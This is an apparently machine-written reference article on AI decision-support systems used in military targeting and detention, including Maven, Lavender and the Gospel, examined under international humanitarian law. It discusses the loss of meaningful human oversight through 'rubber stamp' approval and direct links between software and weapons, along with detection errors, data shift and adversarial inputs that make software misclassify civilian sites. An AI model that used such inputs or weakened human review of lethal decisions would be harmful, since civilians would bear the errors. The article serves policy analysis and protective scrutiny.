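# AI decision-support systems for targeting and detention in armed conflict: risks to human life and the rules that apply

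## What decision-support systems do, and the law they operate under

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to give people information, predictions or recommendations for decisions they make themselves. This distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces use decision-support systems in supply, maintenance and war games as well as in combat. The uses that most directly affect human life are targeting, where the software helps military staff find and rank people and objects to attack, and detention, where it could help them decide whom to hold and for how long. International humanitarian law (IHL), the treaty and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict, applies to both.

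The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the system was in use at every US combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs operations across a region. Journalists have also described Israeli systems in Gaza and several in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

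### Describing, predicting and recommending

A decision-support system can describe a situation, predict something about it, or recommend what to do. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use this division in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A single system may perform one of these functions or all of them.

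Maven was first used to describe what appears in video and images. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of video, far more than analysts could watch. Maven's computer-vision models search such footage and satellite images for objects of interest, and the platform puts a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. Analysts then check the labels.

The usual example of prediction is Skynet, a US National Security Agency program. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) summarises press reports that the agency collected phone records from Pakistan's mobile network and ran them through machine-learning algorithms, which gave each person a score. A high score marked a suspected courier for a terrorist organisation. The system predicted a hidden fact about the present, who someone was, from their travel, contacts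 and calling habits. Skynet was probably only one part of how US agencies identified targets.

Once a user has selected a target, an algorithm in Maven also proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

A single output can combine these functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and monitors respect for IHL, gives an example at the start of *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024). An older tool might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a newer one might report with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank, add that it poses a threat, and recommend striking it with long-range artillery. The newer output combines an observation, an inference and a proposal, which the user has to separate before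 checking any of them.

### What machine learning adds

Militaries used decision-support software for decades before the current wave of AI, and most of it followed rules that programmers had written. For example, a tool that uses an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly applies a fixed formula. It always gives the same answer for the same figures, and a user can redo the calculation by hand. In an experiment published in 2003, one planning aid cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. But these tools worked poorly in disorderly situations. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the main report in the ICRC volume, notes that rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain when developers added too many rules.

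In machine learning, developers train a statistical model on examples instead of writing the rules themselves. They might collect thousands of images in which people have marked the missiles, then run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels. When given a new image, the model measures how closely the object resembles what people labelled "missile" in the training data. The software may display this degree of match as a confidence score.

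Training software on data lets it handle problems for which nobody could write a complete set of rules, but it leaves users without a fixed formula to check. A trained model may give different outputs for similar inputs, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result. Its performance depends on how closely the training data resemble the conditions in which soldiers use it, and an enemy has good reason to change its appearance and behaviour to reduce that resemblance.

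Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have further expanded what decision-support systems can do. Officers can now question Maven in ordinary language, and the models can search thousands of detections from the computer-vision software for patterns over time. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was still supplying this capability in April 2026, although a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use was ending the arrangement. The United States, at least, now uses modern machine learning widely in the roles closest to the use of force, which militaries had not yet done by 2024, according to Holland Michel (2024).

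### The targeting cycle and the people in it

Targeting is the process of choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. National doctrines divide it into phases differently. US doctrine, as stated in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, while Blanchard and Bruun condense several countries' versions into four: setting objectives, developing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap in practice, and staff often return to an earlier one.

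The commander starts the targeting cycle by setting objectives and priorities. US commanders also issue criteria for identifying targets and say who may validate a target or approve the target list, so a subordinate may approve a given strike. AI has been used little at this stage so far, apart from indirect uses such as war games.

Most of the work falls in the second phase. Intelligence analysts study how the enemy's forces, supplies and communications fit together and gather evidence on particular people and places. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting work. Targeting officers in the operations staff and in the force's land, sea and air components use that evidence to nominate targets, rank them by priority and work out which weapon would produce the desired effect. Civil-military staff advise on civilians and protected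 sites. The legal adviser gives an opinion on whether a proposed attack would comply with the law of war and with the force's rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when it may use force. The commander makes the decision and the adviser has no veto, as *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell*, a 2002 account of work at the US European Command, explains. Decision-support systems are most active in this phase, where they nominate and rank targets and can help estimate the harm an attack would do to civilians.

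In the third phase, units plan the mission in detail, confirm the target and attack it. Software can track the target's location until the attack. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly used mobile-phone data to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target reached a given place. Afterwards, analysts compare the damage with what the commander wanted, and the commander decides whether to strike again. AI tools can also help assess the damage.

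Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets and may take weeks or months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during current operations, normally within a 24-hour window, and the same analysts, officers and lawyers may have only minutes to do their work.

AI is reducing the number of people needed for targeting work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares exercises with a war, and it measures efficiency; it does not show how often either team chose the wrong target.

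Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a study of wider military uses of decision-support software by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with his remark. His assurance covers the final decision, but a strike often originates in an earlier phase, when a person or a model selects which of many possible targets will reach the commander.

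In US doctrine, a target is something that staff are *considering* for action. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. The "targets" that software produces are likewise only candidates for action.

### Where the law comes from

The foundation of IHL is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. They protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. They contain many rules on detention but few on choosing and attacking targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out the modern law of attack in detail for international armed conflicts. Additional Protocol II, a much shorter treaty from the same year, covers some non-international conflicts.

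An international armed conflict is one between states, such as the war of the United States and Israel against Iran. The category also includes military occupation. A non-international armed conflict is one between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups, in which the fighting is more intense than riots and isolated violence. The US campaign against the Islamic State, where Maven first went into operation in 2017, involved this kind of conflict. Lawyers disagree about how to classify some conflicts, including the fighting between Israel and Hamas. Many treat it as non-international, while others apply the law of international armed conflict because they regard Gaza as occupied territory.

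Whether a conflict is international affects which rules apply. Prisoner-of-war status exists only in international conflicts. For non-international conflicts, the only provision written specifically for them in the Geneva Conventions is Article 3, common to all four, which requires humane treatment of people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Protocol II adds to it, but only where an armed group controls territory and is fighting the forces of a state that has joined the Protocol. Protocol II forbids attacks on civilians but contains no express rule on proportionality.

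Customary law fills many of these gaps. A customary rule arises when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind states that never joined a treaty on the subject. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to Protocol I. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but did not ratify it, and Israel did not sign. The Protocol therefore did not bind any of the three as a treaty in the 2026 war, but the basic rules on attack applied to them as customary law. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol.

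In a 2005 study of customary IHL, the ICRC concluded that the core rules on attack are customary in both types of conflict. The US government objected the following year to the study's method and to some of the rules it listed. Few dispute that the three principles below bind everyone. The disagreements concern their details, and when a state is not party to Protocol I, a lawyer may have to show that a detail is customary law before relying on it.

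Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, verify targets, minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

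### Who must obey it when software is involved

IHL applies to AI used in armed conflict, although none of its rules deals specifically with AI. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that the established principles of IHL apply to all weapons, including future ones. The ICRC takes the same view of AI technologies in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. States have accepted in UN resolutions that international law governs their military use of AI.

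The law binds the parties to a conflict, whether states or organised armed groups, and the individuals who plan, decide on and carry out operations, but not the software they use. If a system labels an apartment block a command post and a commander attacks it, the legal questions concern what the commander and staff knew, checked and concluded. In the ICRC's view, a person has to make the legal determinations that IHL requires, such as whether a building is a military objective.

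That person may still use a computer. Commanders have to assess the information available from all sources, and a good tool may help them do so. But the ICRC considers it unlikely that someone who relies on a single system's output alone has met this obligation. Its opinion carries weight with governments but does not bind them. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement among states that IHL permits some reliance on automated tools, within limits, but states have not agreed where those limits are.

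### Attack and detention

The same limits matter when deciding whom or what to attack and when deciding whom to detain, and the same analysis can inform either decision. If software flags a man as a probable member of an armed group, a military may put him on a strike list or send a patrol to capture him. The legal tests differ. An attack on a person is lawful only if that person is a combatant or a civilian directly taking part in hostilities, whereas a state may sometimes intern a civilian who has done no fighting, if its security truly requires it. A mistaken detention is also easier to correct than a mistaken strike, because a detainee can challenge the evidence and be released.

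## How decision-support systems differ from autonomous weapons

In their SIPRI study, Blanchard and Bruun compare decision-support systems with autonomous weapons by which phases of the targeting cycle each covers, what role it plays in the decision to attack, how its errors lead to harm, and what legal concern it raises.

Decision-support systems can work in any phase of the cycle, but autonomous weapons work only in the third, when forces carry out the mission.

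The two also differ in what people decide. The people who design and launch an autonomous weapon decide in general terms what it may attack. The weapon carries a target profile, a description that its sensors can recognise, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, and applies it to particular objects. A commander who launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target, may not know which vehicle it will hit or when. The user of a decision-support system decides about a particular building or person.

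The use of AI does not distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems, because a weapon can be autonomous without it. Some experts count landmines as autonomous weapons, for example. Armed forces also want the two technologies for different reasons. An autonomous weapon can operate where the enemy jams radio links or where commanders do not want to send soldiers, while decision-support software helps staff process more data than they could read themselves.

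### One false identification in both systems

To illustrate the third point of the comparison, suppose image-recognition software mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a rocket launcher. The lorry and its driver are civilian, so this is a false positive.

If the software guides a loitering munition, the munition compares the camera image with its target profile, finds a match and dives without requiring human approval. The best chances to prevent the strike came before launch, when the commander could have set a smaller search area or shorter flight time, chosen a stricter profile, or decided not to use the weapon near farms. After launch, a supervisor can stop it only if the weapon has a working radio link and an abort function, and the supervisor notices the mistake in time.

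In a decision-support system, the same software puts a box labelled "rocket launcher" around the lorry on an analyst's screen. The analyst can look at earlier images and see that the lorry came from a farm. The targeting officer can ask for a second source before nominating it, the legal adviser can ask what evidence supports the label, and the commander can refuse the strike. The aircrew may see the pipes through their own camera and break off the attack.

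The main difference is that an activated autonomous weapon will attack if nobody intervenes, while a decision-support system only displays information, such as a label on a possible target, until someone acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun describe the path from error to harm as direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision-support systems, where a person must believe the false output and act on it.

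This is a safety advantage, but its size depends on whether the people in the chain check the facts for themselves. If the analyst wrongly accepts the label "rocket launcher" and everyone afterwards sees only the file, the analyst is the only person who has looked at the lorry. Other software can repeat the error too. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that when several support systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process. For example, a program that matches weapons to targets would plan a strike suitable for a rocket launcher.

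The software can also err by omission, which gives the user no false output to reject. If it fails to show that a family lives behind a workshop, the commander sees only the workshop. A designer's choice about what to leave out can have the same effect as a malfunction, because these tools are meant to filter out most of what is known about an area and show what seems relevant to targeting.

Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore limit what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and let a supervisor stop it, while those for decision-support systems must ensure that users can challenge, correct or ignore an output.

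### The legal worry each one raises

The same rules on attack bind the users of both technologies, but they make the legal judgement at different times and with different information.

The user of an autonomous weapon judges the attack before activating the weapon, and that judgement may no longer be right when the weapon strikes. A road that was empty at launch may be full of civilians an hour later. In the ICRC's view, a person using such a weapon lawfully must be able to predict its effects with reasonable certainty and limit them. That requires knowing how its sensors work, what its target profile covers and how it might fail in the circumstances. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand or predict its behaviour.

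A person who uses a decision-support system can make the judgement later than a user of an autonomous weapon can, with the particular target in view. Because the software does not carry out that judgement, foreseeing what it will do after activation is less of a problem. The concern is instead that people will rely on it too much. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice erodes duties that depend on the context of each attack. By itself, a score of 85 per cent that a vehicle is a tank does not show who is standing next to it or whether 85 per cent is enough. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, makes over-reliance worse.

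Neither concern is exclusive to one technology. A commander who launches a loitering munition may also have trusted software too much when choosing the search area. Still, with autonomous weapons the first thing to examine is how the weapon behaves after launch, while with decision-support systems it is the quality of the person's judgement before the attack.

### The Patriot and its two modes

The distinction is hardest to apply to systems that can work either way. The Patriot, a US air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, uses the same radar, computer and interceptor missiles in its manual and auto-fire modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the selected target without the operator.

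Under the definitions used here, a Patriot battery is an autonomous weapon in auto-fire mode, while in manual mode its computer supports a human decision. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that what a system does can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and its crew's orders, so the distinction may have to be based on how a system is used instead of on the machine itself. The ICRC notes that a software update or a change in military doctrine could turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one.

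Even in manual mode, a person may not catch an error. In March 2003 a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

However, the Patriot is a weapon that also advises its operator, and the overlap it illustrates is in the third phase of the targeting cycle. It is little help in understanding software that helps staff compile a list of buildings a week before any attack. Such software has no setting that would make it fire, but it could still become part of something that works like an autonomous weapon, either because it is connected to one or because of how people use it.

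### Passing a target profile to a weapon

Developers have begun to connect decision-support software to weapons. In some experimental programmes, software linked to a fire-control system automatically aims a weapon at a target. The user may still decide whether to fire, but fewer steps remain between a mistaken output and a strike.

Connecting a decision-support system directly to a weapon could remove the human decision to attack. Suppose a support system analyses phone records and video, classifies a man as a member of an armed group, and produces a profile of his face and vehicle. If the system sends that profile straight to an armed drone that searches for a match and attacks, nobody has decided to attack this man. Someone who examined the two parts separately might miss this, because the software only makes recommendations and the drone only attacks what matches the profile it receives.

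The ICRC's submission recommends that militaries must not use support systems to generate target profiles or recommendations that "feed directly into weapon systems" designed or used to target human beings autonomously. This follows from its position on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty prohibiting those that target people, because it sees a significant risk of violations and considers such weapons ethically unacceptable. A profile made hours before an attack cannot establish that a person is a lawful target, because that can depend on what they are doing at the time, and a fighter who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected from attack.

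The recommendation would still allow commanders to use software to look for enemy fighters, as long as a person decides on each attack. It does not cover profiles of objects such as tanks or radars, for which the ICRC proposes strict limits instead of a complete ban. It is also preliminary, and states are free to reject it.

Much depends on what "directly" means. If an officer has to press a button before the profile reaches the drone, a military could argue that the connection is no longer direct. The ICRC's first recommendation covers this case because it calls for human control and judgement in every decision that puts life at risk, and pressing a button does not by itself provide either.

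### Approval that adds nothing

The same problem arises even when the software is not connected to a weapon, if the person using it approves whatever it proposes. Blanchard and Bruun call a support system used this way a "de facto" autonomous weapon. The ICRC describes the person as a "human rubber stamp".

Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to recommend targets from combined intelligence data. A person formally authorised each strike, but the reported workflow was meant to produce recommendations quickly and move from recommendation to attack with little delay. They warn that such a system could become an autonomous weapon unless the military decides carefully who may authorise a strike, under what conditions and with how much automation. They do not conclude that the Gospel became one.

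A quick approval can still be a meaningful check, since an officer may need only seconds to confirm that a missile is heading for a ship. But approval adds nothing when the officer has no information besides the software's output, lacks the time or authority to question it, or is expected to say yes. One way to test this is to ask whether the same strikes would have gone ahead if the software had approved them itself. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

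In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Using the reported Israeli systems as a case study, they dispute the assumption, which they see as widespread, that support systems are harmless because they merely add to human decision-making.

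Unlike an autonomous weapon, a support system with a careless approver can be brought back under human judgement without rebuilding the software. The military can give the approver more time, more evidence and permission to refuse. But nobody may notice that this is needed, because the records will contain a person's approval for every strike.

### A firm line or a case-by-case test

Because of these borderline cases, people disagree about whether the rules should draw a firm line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. Supporters of a firm line argue that different risks need different rules. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants a treaty that limits the types of target, the area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make. Most of these limits would make little sense for software that compiles a list. For support systems, the ICRC recommends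 displays that let users question an output, training in how the software works, and new tests whenever its use changes.

A firm distinction also keeps negotiations manageable. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if states added decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, they would either discuss only the few systems that most resemble weapons or cover so much that the discussion became superficial. A prohibition also needs a clear category so that soldiers and manufacturers know what it forbids.

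Some would judge each use separately. They argue that a rule based on categories is easy to avoid if a switch, as on the Patriot, or a nominal human approval can move a system from one category to the other. They would instead ask which tasks the software performs and which the person performs, whether the software connects to a weapon, and who can authorise an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) goes further and proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

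Systems also change after a military classifies them. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls this "intention creep". Its example is Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it. A classification based on Maven's original use would have revealed little about the risks of using it for targeting.

A case-by-case test is hard to apply because it needs facts that armed forces rarely publish, such as how long an officer looked at the evidence and how often officers refuse. Outsiders can more easily establish whether a weapon can fire without an operator. The ICRC in effect combines the two approaches. It wants a firm prohibition where software selects people and a weapon attacks them with no human decision in between. For most other uses of support systems, it sets conditions that depend on the task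 and the setting.

### What the label changes under US policy

In the United States, the internal rules that apply to a system depend on how it is labeled. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive governs the development and fielding of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and that the revision left its core unchanged.

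The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as this reference does. The definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quotes in full, includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find and rank potential targets. A Patriot battery therefore falls under the directive in both modes.

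The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. Senior officials must also approve any autonomous weapon before the Department of Defense develops it, unless an exemption applies. The 2012 version exempted human-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets. A Patriot battery defending an air base in auto-fire mode fits that description.

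The label has had less effect than these rules suggest. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that high-level officials can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

The directive does not cover software that only produces target lists, because such software is not a weapon system. It therefore does not require a senior review of the software, however many targets it nominates, though IHL and the force's rules of engagement still apply to the strikes. A House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to systems used for planning and target development. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, one analyst called this a "big change". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 separately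 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI comparison distinguishes systems that carry out a decision from those that inform one, whereas the first test under the US directive is whether the software belongs to a weapon. The directive therefore covers software that ranks incoming missiles for a Patriot operator, even though the operator decides whether to fire, but its 2023 text does not cover software that ranks a thousand buildings for a commander to bomb.

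## How data becomes a list of targets, and where errors enter

A chain of programs produces a ranked list of buildings or people, and most of these programs use another program's output. Armed forces collect data, and software merges it on a map. Detection models label objects in images, and scoring models rate people by their behaviour. Someone sets the minimum score for inclusion, and further software ranks the remaining targets and proposes a weapon for each. An error can enter at any of these steps, and later programs will usually process it as correct data.

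### Maven's origin and parts

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven by memo in 2017 and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Its stated purpose was only to find objects in drone video. Google supplied early technology but let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018, and Cukor turned to Palantir for the map-based interface he wanted. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on the project appeared in 2026, told The Wire China that some of its founders always had targeting in mind, although for several years people avoided the word even in internal discussions. Her account fits poorly with the idea that Maven came to be used for targeting because its operators experimented.

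Maven is the whole programme, including the computer-vision models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the models' detections beside other data. Palantir runs the platform, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, has produced many of the vision models, and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have supplied algorithms. A wrong label may therefore come from an organisation that had no part in building the platform. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

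### Collecting and merging data

Maven takes in drone video, satellite and infrared images, radar, intercepted communications and written reports. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has grown since. Maven puts all this on one map, where an analyst can move from a radar return to a photograph of the same spot. This saves analysts a lot of work. Cukor estimated that they used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

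Data collection can leave gaps. Maven's developers found years of old drone video in cupboards but could not load it into current systems. When they tried to build a model that finds submarines, they learned that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission. On a map, an area that no sensor has covered can look the same as an area where nothing has happened.

Merging data can link facts that do not belong together. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional strike that uses real types of technology. Someone carries a phone into a monitored building, and software matches its SIM card to the registered owner, a 30-year-old man called Christo, although someone else may be carrying it. Another program translates a text message from the phone as "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, cannot reach a translator and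 accepts the translation. In the file, Christo now appears to have announced an attack, but nobody has checked that he had the phone or that the translation is correct.

Records can also be out of date. On 28 February 2026 a US Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian officials put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary findings of a military investigation, officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates using Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the building as a military target. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed public entrances and a painted sports field.

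It is uncertain how much AI contributed. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which resembles one from 1999, when the CIA relied on old maps and an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) blames the speed of the process, arguing that staff could not check targets fast enough to keep up. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was outdated. If so, someone had noticed the problem, and the software's speed would have mattered less. Outdated databases were a problem before AI, but any platform that draws on them can show a ten-year-old label beside current video.

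### Detecting objects in images

A detection model turns an image into labelled boxes, often with confidence scores. The labels on Maven's training images were poor at first. Volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on the images in frustration. Commercial firms had mixed success, and the NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling. A wrong label matters more than one analyst's mistake because the model can learn to repeat it on every similar image.

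*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. It also says that early models labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses in 2017, and that in Afghanistan in 2018 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

The best-known test figures come from Maven's early testing, in which the system identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its rate fell to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times traces the figures to a Bloomberg report from 2024, so they describe models at least two years older than those in the Iran war. The figures also do not show how often the system labels other objects, such as tractors, as tanks. The review of Manson's book reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment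 in Ukraine. At that rate, analysts searching a 500-square-kilometre district would have to reject 5,000 false detections.

The drop in snow is an example of data shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions of its use. Models' success rates fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help assess battle damage. Maven's team collected satellite images of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms. Scores recovered, but retraining took time, and a military that relies on AI for speed may need it most in the first days of a war.

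Data shift can also recur after a model has worked well. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the US 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. The repair depended on soldiers noticing the problem, which is easier when a model labels a cloud as a bus than when it fails to label something.

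Newer evidence is more favourable but less specific. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's Maven models detect, classify and track objects at least as accurately as humans. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from a US think tank that promotes AI in national security, calls the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. These general judgements cannot replace the old scores without comparable tests. Manson, who interviewed people in the programme, found that a model could recognise a Chinese destroyer but that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone wanted. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking.

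Speed can protect civilians. Shortly before one US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view. When Maven's team later ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second.

A model can give high confidence scores even when most of its detections are wrong. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental US targeting algorithm was right only 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Engineers call a model well calibrated when its scores match its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 detections scored at 90 per cent are correct. A model that is well calibrated in the desert can be badly calibrated in snow, so a score is useful only if testers have compared the model's scores with the truth in similar conditions.

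Opponents also try to cause errors. Matviyuk, who works with semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that someone could also design inputs that make software classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective. She adds that if fighters misuse one ambulance or school bus, a poorly trained system might start treating all ambulances or school buses as targets.

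### Scoring people by their behaviour

A scoring model compares a person's records, such as calls, contacts, movements and social media posts, with those of people whom analysts have already identified as members of an armed group. It then gives the person a score, which is high if the records are similar. Skynet did this with Pakistani phone records, and Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza, also scored people.

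In the Airwars story, Christo scores seven out of ten, and the system classifies anyone with seven or more as a member of the opposing army. About 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections belong to that army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. If Christo has a brother in that army, most of this evidence could be innocent, because he would probably call his brother, share friends with him and visit the area where he serves. A model that treats these signs as independent counts that one relationship several times as evidence of membership.

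Scores are harder to check than detections. An analyst can look again at a supposed tank, but membership of an armed group is not visible in a photograph. The labels used for training usually come from earlier intelligence judgements, which may be wrong. If analysts tended to record any man near an attack as a fighter, a model trained on their files will give men in such places higher scores. Testing the model against the same files would make it look accurate.

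### Choosing a threshold

Scores become a list of targets only after someone sets a threshold. The share of innocent people on that list depends on how many fighters the system catches, how many other people it wrongly flags, and the base rate (the share of the population who are fighters).

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a military uses a system to score 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. The system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. The resulting list contains 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians, so 26 per cent of the 36,700 people on it are civilians.

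If only 5,000 of the adults were fighters and the system worked exactly as well as before, it would flag 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians, so 69 per cent of the list would be wrong. The number of civilians flagged would barely change, but there would be far fewer fighters to find.

The general formula is:

share of the list that is wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [s × b + f(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of fighters the system flags, and f is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. In the first case b is 0.03, s is 0.9 and f is 0.01, which gives 0.0097 ÷ (0.027 + 0.0097), or 0.26.

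Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. The system correctly classifies 98.7 per cent of all adults in the first case and 99.0 per cent in the second, although the second list is much worse. Test results can also be misleading if developers test the system on equal numbers of fighters and civilians. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flags in such a test will be civilians, but that share will be much higher in a city where few people are fighters.

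Moving the threshold changes both s and f. A stricter threshold flags fewer civilians but misses more fighters, and a looser one does the reverse. The table adds two invented threshold settings to the example.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged, of 30,000 | Civilians flagged | Share of list that is wrong | Share wrong if only 5,000 are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 60% of fighters, 0.1% of others | 18,000 | 970 | 5% | 25% |
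| Middle: flags 90% of fighters, 1% of others | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 69% |
| Loose: flags 96% of fighters, 5% of others | 28,800 | 48,500 | 63% | 91% |

Going from the strict to the middle setting adds 9,000 fighters and 8,730 civilians, or about one civilian for each extra fighter. Going from the middle to the loose setting adds 1,800 fighters and 38,800 civilians, or almost 22 civilians for each extra fighter. A commander can always lengthen the list by lowering the threshold, without any new intelligence, but the added names will tend to be the least reliable.

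The error rate of a list can differ from the error rate of the strikes, because analysts may remove many of the civilians before anyone attacks, and some people on the list may never become targets. But the analysts need to know roughly what proportion of names they should expect to reject. An analyst who has heard that the system is 99 per cent accurate may expect to reject one name in a hundred, when in the first case the right proportion is about one in four.

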